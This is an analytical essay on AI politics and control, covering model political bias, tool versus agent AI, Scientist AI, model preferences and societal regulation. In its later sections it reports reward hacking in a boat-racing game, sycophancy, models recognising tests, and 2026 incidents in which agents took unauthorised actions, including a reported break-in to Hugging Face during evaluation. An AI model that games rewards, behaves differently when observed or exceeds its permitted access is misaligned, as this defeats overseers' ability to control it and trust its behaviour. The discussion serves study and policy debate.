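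Barmettler then gave the leading models official information on 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. On the questionnaire, the eight models he compared had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. Barmettler concluded that the models behave more like cautious civil servants than left-wing politicians.

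The referendums may be a poorer test of judgement than they look, because they took place between March 2021 and March 2026 and the models' training data probably included many of the results. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the winning side 47 times out of 48. A model that reproduced results from its training data would look centrist, because centrist parties are often on the winning side in Switzerland.

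Even so, the experiment weakens a common argument for a general left-wing bias. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many studies use poor methods, but treats their number as convincing. If most of them rely on similar questionnaires, they may share the same fault, and more of them would add little. *IssueBench* (2025) is better evidence because it uses about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help. It found "strikingly similar biases" in eight models on most of the issues it covered.

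Buyl and colleagues and Barmettler could both be right, because they asked models about different topics. A Chinese and an American company may train their models on much the same text about minimum wages, and neither government has much reason to care how a model answers questions about a Swiss one. But the Chinese government cares a great deal about Hong Kong. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested nine models on 24 issues, including Tibet and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and found that answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while those from most of the other models opposed it. A developer's country seems to affect a model's answers most on questions that the country's government considers sensitive.

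### Did anyone intend the slant?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated when a national slant enters a model. For each of seven companies, they tested a base model and the finished chat model made from it. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles so that a tendency to side against aggressors would not be mistaken for national bias.

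Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction one would expect from where their makers are based. With only seven models, coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from near neutrality to average odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour and was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

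Qwen's preference shrank by only about half when the researchers told the model to be as neutral as possible. It also extended to invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong above the English-sounding Bretherland, and the French model Mistral did the reverse.

This is good evidence that the slant is a lasting property of Qwen, but weaker evidence about where it came from. Bladon and Bent accept that a base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. They also can't tell whether a company intended the slant or produced it by accident while training the model to be helpful and polite. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, treats the outcomes of all existing AI systems as mainly the result of design decisions, including random factors and errors. That keeps responsibility with the companies but doesn't help determine which outcomes they wanted.

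Van de Poel and Kroes's distinction between intended, embodied and realised value helps because it allows different political slants to be classified differently. The German model Teuken is the clearest case of an embodied slant. Its makers said they designed it to reflect European values, and in Buyl and colleagues' results it stood out as strongly progressive and pluralist in French and Spanish.

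The case of Qwen is less certain. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so it is plausible that Alibaba intended Qwen to favour China. But 01.AI, another Chinese company, works under the same rules, and its model Yi moved slightly against China in post-training. If Alibaba did not intend the preference, Qwen favours China without embodying that preference in van de Poel and Kroes's sense, just as the tomato harvester favoured large farms although nobody designed it to.

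The broader lean to the left is probably also unintended in most cases, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic say they want even-handed models. Some of the slant appears only when people use the models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models adapted their answers strongly to users' stated political views, and much less to other personal details. A socialist and a conservative may therefore get differently slanted answers from the same model, though this adaptability itself comes from training.

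A developer can be excused for a political slant it did not intend, but only until researchers publish evidence of it. A company that could then reduce the slant but does not has decided that it is acceptable, just as the engineers who added sorters to a harvester accepted effects that were already known.

Companies could answer that nobody can build a neutral model, and Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, agrees. He told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality can't even be defined, because any answer has to emphasise some things over others. He is right that a model can't be neutral on every subject at once. But a company can still test for particular kinds of unfairness, for example by checking whether its model writes equally good speeches for two rival parties.

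De Bie would rather have governments prevent AI monopolies than enforce neutrality, much as democracies protect a free press instead of requiring each newspaper to be neutral. This approach would work only if competing models differed. Barmettler found that leading models agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians in the same party did (92.3% versus 88.6%). A market with many suppliers would still let a dissatisfied group build a different model if it had the money.

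### Does the cost of computing favour central control?

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about eightyfold in five years. If only a few companies and governments can pay, a few people will decide what the most capable models do. A state will also find it much easier to take over a few huge data centres than thousands of small ones. This reasoning resembles Chandler's argument that railways needed central managers.

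Open-weight models are the main evidence against it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and when a company publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Bladon and Bent ran all 14 of their models on a single gaming graphics card. The strongest open models need much more hardware. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, or about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A university or medium-sized company can run a model of that size on a server with several specialised chips, but few households can.

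Open models are also less capable than the best closed ones, though not by much. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Nearly all the best Chinese models were open-weight, while the best American ones were closed. A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models from all countries lagged by about three months on average. On either estimate, a leading company keeps any particular ability to itself for months rather than decades. A few months could still be decisive if the ability were, for example, breaking into a rival's computers.

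Open weights also let others reverse some of a developer's political choices. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided, including ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity didn't have to pay for the original training again. If a company keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders can't do this, though users can still give the model instructions.

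Winner distinguishes between what a technology requires and what it is compatible with. Training a frontier model requires a large concentration of chips, electricity and money under a common plan, but it doesn't require a private company or an authoritarian state to own them. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer, although it was well behind the frontier. Using a model some months behind the frontier requires no central authority.

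The cost of computing favours central control of AI but does not make it necessary. Most people use AI through a few companies' services because that is easier than running a model themselves, and serving millions of users takes large data centres. Open models also depend on the companies that train them, any of which can keep its next model secret. Governments could counteract the tendency towards central control by paying for public models.

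### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Easy copying helps make AI widely available, but if a published model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall every copy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some inventions might be so dangerous in private hands that only extensive surveillance could make them safe.

Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey balls, which are mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. As an example, he imagined that the laws of physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban glass, metal and electricity, and among billions of people a few would want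 to use the bomb.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably prevent states from harming one another, and people have very varied motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

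Bostrom considered four remedies: restricting technological development, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, much more effective policing, and stronger global government. He thought the world would need stronger global government if a weapon gave the advantage to whichever country struck first, and policing good enough to stop almost every attempt if the danger were the easy bomb. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while computers checked for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officers. He supposed this might cost $140 a person each year. At that rate, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

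This is the strongest form of Winner's second claim, because the technology would require a new kind of authority over all of society as well as within one industry. Denis Hayes had made a similar argument about nuclear power, and France's experience was evidence against it. But France can control its plutonium by guarding the few plants it passes through, which wouldn't work for Bostrom's bomb because the ingredients are in every house.

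The amount of surveillance a dangerous invention requires depends mainly on how many people could use it. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if given the chance. If all eight billion people could do it, there would be 800 such people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. If only 10,000 specialists could do it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.001, and a government could vet the specialists and leave everyone else alone.

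Bostrom claimed only that nobody could reasonably be confident that his hypothesis was false. It is hard to test because it concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. The evidence so far suggests that mass killing is harder than making a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money, trained chemists and its own nerve gas factory, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed little more than a dozen people. This evidence comes from past weapons, and future ones may be easier to use well.

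Surveillance could itself be the disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that new technology could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely, especially a world government, which would have no foreign rivals to show its subjects a better life. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Bostrom recognised this danger but thought it might be worth accepting if the alternative was near-certain devastation. Nobody knows either probability well enough to settle the question. False alarms would also make surveillance hard to use in practice. If a system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people worldwide, and officers would have to find the 800 dangerous people among them.

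Defence may also improve enough to make such surveillance unnecessary. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better indoor air filters, faster vaccines and more secure software. This seems promising against viruses and cyberattacks, but it would do little against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb.

An AI model would come close to that bomb if anyone who downloaded it could use it to make a virus that could cause a pandemic. But unlike the bomb in Bostrom's example, the most capable models have to be trained in large data centres, which officials can find and inspect without watching anyone at home. A government could test a new model there and forbid the company to publish its weights, though this would bring the central control that open models help to avoid. After publication, it would have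 to search for copies, watch the people who might use them, or protect everyone against the virus.

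## Whether AI systems are tools or agents, 2012 to 2026

A government that searches for copies of a dangerous model is worried about who might use it. But a model could also do harm while carrying out an ordinary task for someone who meant no harm. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed avoiding this by building AI that gives advice and leaves any action to people.

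### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a charity that expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people. The charity assumed the machine would act on the world to achieve goals, so it wanted to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky thought the charity was planning for the wrong kind of machine. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the argument that the machine's goals were safe.

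Karnofsky preferred something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it and its likely results to the user. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it isn't instructed to get the action done. He thought nearly all software already worked this way, so tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

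Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the charity, disagreed about the software. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that a computer rearranges its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking anyone's permission. He argued that people notice the few programs that ask them questions, and that programmers leave people out wherever consulting them takes more effort than their advice is worth.

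Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess computer that recommends moving a pawn can justify the move only with a search through billions of positions. If a machine proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm on their own that the protein would fold as predicted. They could make the protein and test it, but some plans cannot be tested on a small scale first.

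In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the user would depend on the tool's own summary of its plans. A detailed plan might consist of funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a long series of commands, and nobody could judge it without being told what it would lead to. If the tool chose summaries by how well people would later rate them, it could make a terrible plan sound attractive. Some readers objected that Armstrong had given the tool a motive it didn't need, since a tool asked for a bridge design can report the highest-scoring one whether or not anybody builds it.

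Whether a program is a tool or an agent depends on what it scores. Google Maps scores routes. If it scored messages by what drivers did after reading them, it would tend to display whatever wording made drivers obey, whether or not it was true. A program can therefore have no power to act and still select its words for their effects on people. Today's chatbots partly fit that description because developers train them to give answers that human raters prefer, so even a chatbot that can only talk is in this respect less of a tool than Google Maps. This training probably helps explain why chatbots flatter their users.

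### Why tools might not stay tools

An AI system will remain a tool only if its owners are content with advice. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that few owners would be, because agents are more profitable and better at learning.

The profit argument is mostly about speed. If a program takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve the result, a firm that drops the approval saves 10% of the time. If a better program does the same job in one minute, dropping the approval saves half. The firm has more reason to do without the reviewer each time the program improves, even though she works as fast as before. She may also get worse at reviewing. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about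 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a metallurgist knows that a new alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to a thousandth of a degree. If she chooses each test to halve the remaining range, she needs 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, she needs about a million. Branwen added that an agent can always just give advice, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

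The alloy example shows the value of having a program choose the tests, but the program doesn't have to carry them out. It could recommend each of the 20 temperatures, and a technician could heat the sample. The main drawback would be delay, so this argument often depends on speed. It is strongest where a system needs millions of trials, as when it learns a computer game, because no technician could run that many.

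Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release one would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people launching unsafe agents. But the firm in the example is saving a minute per job, not racing for power, and nobody there need feel reckless.

### How the prediction fared

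In April 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Effective Altruism Forum users discussed which side had been right in a thread titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another thought developers were plainly heading towards agents, and promised to admit a serious mistake if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

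By 2026, Karnofsky looked right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. A language model only produces text, and it becomes an agent when another program runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model. A developer can leave out that program and sell the same model as a chatbot. But anyone else with access to the model can write the program themselves, as hobbyists did within weeks of GPT-4's release.

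The best evidence on how long agents work alone concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its maker, Anthropic, analysed millions of interactions in a study published in February 2026. In the longest 0.1% of turns, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The length of a typical turn hardly changed, and the median was about 45 seconds, according to the news site The Decoder.

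The long runs lengthened smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic inferred that better models did not fully explain the increase, and that existing models could work more independently than they did. This supports Branwen's prediction that people would stop checking because checking takes time and effort. It also means that users could take back some of the autonomy.

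Much longer figures also circulate, but they measure the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person at the point where a model fails half the time. A model that did two days' work in half an hour would score very high on METR's scale, but its run would still count as short in Anthropic's study. The newsletter Latent Space quotes Anthropic's warning about this difference, made when METR's figure was about five hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure.

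Agents have also spread quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of code projects on GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that the longest-running 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour, and that over 80% of long turns had little supervision. Its figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

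Karnofsky's forecast of what people would build by default has failed in programming. It is too early to tell elsewhere, because other industries are only starting to try agents, according to The Decoder. Agents' mistakes are also unusually easy to fix in programming, since automatic tests catch many of them and programmers can restore an earlier version of the code. A hospital can't undo a mistake on a patient in the same way, so it may keep its reviewers for longer.

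### Scientist AI

The current form of Karnofsky's proposal comes from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They suggested using it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

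Karnofsky had taken it for granted that a tool would simply report its calculations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to specify how to train such a system. The design has three stages:

1. **Preparing the data.** A program rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. If somebody writes "Don't switch me off", the record states that this person wrote those words on this date. The model then has to explain why a person would write them, instead of learning to produce such pleas itself.
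2. **Training.** The model learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given this fixed data and some starting assumptions. Nothing that happens after somebody uses an answer ever affects its training. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.
3. **Releasing answers.** Separate code asks the model how likely a specified harm is if the system gives its answer, and how likely if it doesn't. If the difference is too large, the system withholds the answer.

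The last stage compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) if the system answers and if it stays silent. Suppose the odds are one to a million if it stays silent and one to a thousand if it answers. Answering multiplies the odds by 1,000, which adds about 6.9 to their natural logarithm. A system with a threshold of 5 would withhold the answer, although harm would still be very unlikely.

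Consequence invariance directly addresses Armstrong's worry, because training never favours a summary for its effect on the reader. But an honest prediction can still change what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a candidate is certain to win, some of her supporters may stay at home. The 2025 paper therefore suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

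Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The harms they consider would require the model to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster requires the model to underestimate danger in 20 particular answers, with a one in ten chance of doing so in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. In practice, a single gap in the data can cause many related errors, so this figure is unreliable. The paper's theorem is more rigorous, but it also depends on assumptions, mainly that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them.

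*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero, presents its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It excludes people who misuse honest answers, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The paper also sets requirements for the program that prepares the data but doesn't supply a finished one.

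The design follows LawZero's stated principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring any particular outcome. Branwen would probably accept this and still expect agents to win customers. LawZero has in effect conceded that they will, since it now recommends Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents and is researching agentic extensions of its own. This retreat is sensible because an automatic check can be far quicker than a human reviewer, so firms would gain less by removing it. But a guardrail makes agents easier to sell, and Karnofsky wanted tools to replace them.

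### Tool, agent, environment or creature

Outside the technical literature, people mostly argue about whether to call AI a tool or an agent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He has compared it to a knife that decides whether to cut salad or commit murder. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes Harari's claim as an example of an increasingly common error. She argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on what it does. In her view, machines can't do this, so talk of AI agents draws attention away from the people who design and control them.

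Margaryan sets stricter criteria for agency than Harari does, and people have long disputed which criteria to use. A coding agent clearly decides things in Harari's sense, since nobody tells it which files to open, but it may still lack everything Margaryan requires. They disagree more seriously about who will gain power. Harari fears that AI will take it from people, while Margaryan fears that the owners of AI will take it from everyone else. Both could happen at once if a company used a system it didn't fully control to gain power over its customers.

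Margaryan also writes that AI should remain firmly under human control. The Chinese philosopher Yang Qingfeng (2025) observes that people who call AI an assistant to humans seem to be describing it, but are usually saying what it ought to be. Someone can therefore agree with Margaryan about how people should treat AI and still doubt that a particular system is under anyone's control today.

*Just a metatool*, by Jon Dron of Athabasca University in Canada, notes that people call a dish sponge a tool because a person does the washing with it, but call a dishwasher an appliance because it does the washing itself. Dron thinks generative AI is more like a sheepdog, which takes commands from a shepherd but works out how to move the sheep. He adds that a dog, unlike AI, has wants of its own. He also asks whose tool a system is. Amazon's search could easily find exactly what a shopper wants, but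 shoppers have to wade through things Amazon would like them to buy, so if it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's. This improves on Margaryan's picture of a human at the helm, because that human may not be the one using the system.

Michael Sacasas, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, argues in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026) that AI is an environment rather than a tool. In his view, people can put down a tool, but an environment changes how they perceive and choose, even if they use everything in it carefully. One of his readers, who works at a company of 600,000 people, reported that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one.

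That is an anecdote, as Sacasas says himself, and a fair test would compare those teams with similar ones that didn't use AI. But his general point doesn't depend on the anecdote. A family in a suburb without buses can't stop using its car, even though the car has no goals. "Environment" describes what a technology does to people who have arranged their lives around it, so Sacasas could be right whether AI is an agent or a tool.

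In his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said that developers grow these systems more than they make them. One of his examples was a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded it for scoring points instead of finishing the race. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over, and scored about 20% more than human players while its boat caught fire and rammed other boats.

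The boat illustrates Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes, but it is weak evidence that an AI system is a creature, since a thermostat fixed above a radiator also reliably does the wrong thing. Clark had better evidence in recent models that sometimes seem to recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues list the same ability among their reasons for concern. An engineer can trust a test of a thermostat because it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. When a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of how it will behave otherwise. Clark's employer, Anthropic, sells these systems, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Neither fact affects whether the models recognise tests, which other researchers can check.

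The alignment researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, argues that developers who train a model to present itself as just a tool are training it to lie, because such an intelligent model must have developed opinions that differ from the average person's. *Do we have to train AI as a creature*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his argument. He praises Anthropic, whose written constitution for Claude discusses the model's wellbeing, and accuses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of deceptively claiming to have no preferences.

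The post's writer, who runs workshops on healthy uses of technology, worries more about teenagers who confide in chatbots. The writer would accept training a model as a creature if that made it more honest, but wants the public to keep thinking of it as a tool. These aims are compatible, since a company can train a model one way and describe it to customers another way, as long as the description is true. A developer could test Dalrymple's claim about lying by taking two copies of one base model, training one to deny having preferences and the other to report any preferences its choices reveal, and then comparing how honest they are about unrelated matters. However, the first model would be lying about its preferences only if it had some.

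### Do models have stable preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer, in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample and fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and predicts that the language model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

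Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If its answers fit no such scale, it has no coherent preferences in this sense.

The answers of larger models fitted better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the researchers let models answer freely instead of choosing between two options, the largest ones picked the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

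The result that attracted most attention was that GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers had asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country, in which value equals *a* × ln(number) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*) / *a*. When the values of *b* differ by 0.1, the rate is about 1.1 to 1 if *a* is 1 and about 7.4 to 1 if *a* is 0.05. If a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a slight preference between nationalities can therefore look like a very unequal valuation.

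Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave reasons for doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They studied claims that models share the values of particular cultures, and found that changes that should not matter, such as the layout of the answer options, shifted the results considerably. A model's agreement with a culture on some questions poorly predicted its agreement on others, and telling a model to answer as a member of a given culture had erratic effects. When they returned to the question about lives and allowed GPT-4o to say that it had no preference between nationalities, it mostly did.

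These findings can be reconciled. Mazeika and colleagues showed that large models answer consistently when the format stays the same, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that the answers can change when the format does. Similarly, a voter might rank five candidates in the same order whenever a pollster requires a ranking, but say she has no preference when the pollster allows that answer. Her ranking isn't random, but it gives little reason to expect her to go to any trouble to vote.

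Evidence from 2026 suggests that some model preferences partly persist despite instructions, since Qwen kept about half of its leaning towards China even when Bladon and Bent told it to be neutral. Other preferences are less stable, such as political slants that change with the user's views. Stability seems to vary with the model and the topic, so the question of whether models have preferences is too general to have one answer.

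None of these experiments shows what a model would do to satisfy a preference. Even if a model answers a questionnaire very consistently, the preference it reports may not affect how it works as an agent. A better test would give the agent a real task in which it could satisfy the supposed preference only by doing the task less well, and count how often it did so.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

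In 2026, agents from several developers took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. On one reading, the agents were pursuing goals and treated the limits on them as obstacles. On the other, people had set up the systems carelessly, by leaving a connection open or giving an instruction that didn't rule out what the agents did. Margaryan and those who see AI as a normal technology would presumably favour the second reading.

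Dron's sheepdog helps to show why the readings are compatible. Suppose a farmer leaves a gate open, and his dog runs through it and chases the neighbour's sheep. The open gate explains how the dog got out but not why it chased the sheep, since a tractor parked beside the same gate would have stayed where it was. The farmer is responsible, partly because he knew he owned a dog.

Likewise, an open connection explains how an agent could reach a system, but something about the agent explains why it did. The agent need not have had a goal of its own. An agent told to pass a test, and trained with rewards for passing tests, may look for the answers wherever it can find them. This is enough to make it goal-directed, but it is not evidence that the agent wanted freedom or power, or that it would have done anything without being given a task.

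Several developers had such incidents, so one careless employee can't explain them all. A defender of the first reading can point out that the developers' models were all trained in ways that reward finishing the task. But the companies also compete in the same market and are all tempted to save time on precautions, so the number of incidents doesn't show how much the models are to blame.

Experiments could separate the causes better. A developer can rebuild the situation in isolation, close the gap and run the agent a hundred times. If the agent nearly always stops at the closed gap and reports the problem, the set-up caused most of the trouble. If it often looks for another way around, the developer has to change the agent as well. Repeating the runs with an explicit order to stay inside the system would show whether better instructions help, and by how much. The developer would also have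 to make sure the agent couldn't tell it was being tested.

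## Controlling AI through society or through the systems

If a developer closes a loophole and finds that its agent keeps looking for ways around the fix, the developer can retrain the agent or take away some of its tools. This is system-level control, which makes an AI system safe through its training, design and technical limits. A government could instead fine the developer, or a hospital could refuse to buy the agent. This is societal control, which works through law, markets, institutions, professional norms and public choice.

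People's views of technology affect which kind of control they prefer. Van de Poel traced this influence in the AI debate of 2020. Optimists who think technology follows its own laws urge governments to spend heavily on AI before their competitors do. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each country's spending gives the others a reason to spend. Van de Poel thinks pessimists who share the assumption, such as Stephen Hawking, may give useful early warnings but offer few ideas for developing AI better. That criticism is a little unfair, since people who feared a machine takeover did much of the early work on how to specify a machine's goals.

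The view that people build their values into technology has led to lists of principles. In 2019, for example, an expert group advising the European Commission named four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Van de Poel finds such principles useful but thinks they leave out two problems: competition may make AI much harder to control than the people who wrote the principles hope, and systems that learn may behave in ways nobody foresaw.

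Because he favours co-evolution, Van de Poel concludes that society should introduce AI gradually, through small guided trials, as it does with new medicines. This would postpone lock-in and give society time to learn, which is one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. But a drug company waits for trial results because a regulator can keep the drug off the market and makes its rivals wait too. AI systems, unlike drugs, can also act outside the trial. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, as the testing organisation METR described in a report that August. Gradual introduction therefore needs a regulator that can make competitors wait and technical limits that hold during the trial.

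Steve Watson, an education researcher, goes further in the University of Cambridge's *Don't worry about Generative AI. It's just part of our cyborg-like future*. He compares generative AI to a legal system, which responds only to what fits its own categories and changes as new cases arrive. He suggests that people should see AI as part of their growing entanglement with technology "instead of simply trying to control" it. But he also says that developers adjust a chatbot when users find a new way to trick it. A regulator can give orders to those developers, so the entanglement is no reason to give up on controlling AI.

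### The case for societal control

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for societal control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

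They first argue that AI's effects arrive slowly, because a better method changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use that product. Electric motors had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Later evidence partly fits this pattern. In *The State of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

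Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that training can make a model safe from misuse, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. Someone planning a fraud can ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or theft. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff who can recognise fraud.

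Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears that competition will make AI companies neglect safety by pointing to earlier industries. Companies in steamboats, mining and meatpacking often cut corners on safety when the harm fell on others, and regulation ended those races by making companies pay for it. In self-driving cars, Waymo, the cautious company, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because car crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators did much worse with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition between countries is likely to be fiercest there.

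Their overall strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Whatever AI turns out to be, they recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, but concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

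Liu Yongmou reaches a similar conclusion from his choice theory, which holds that control depends on people's will and on what they are willing to give up. He objects to treating technology as an independent entity because this easily leads people to believe they have already lost control. He also finds the idea of co-evolution too detached, since people and machines might evolve together until people died out. Liu describes uncertainty about what AI will become as a new "veil of ignorance". In the original idea from political philosophy, people who don't know their place in a future society have reason to protect its weakest members. Liu thinks that people who don't know what AI will become must still choose their strategy from a human point of view.

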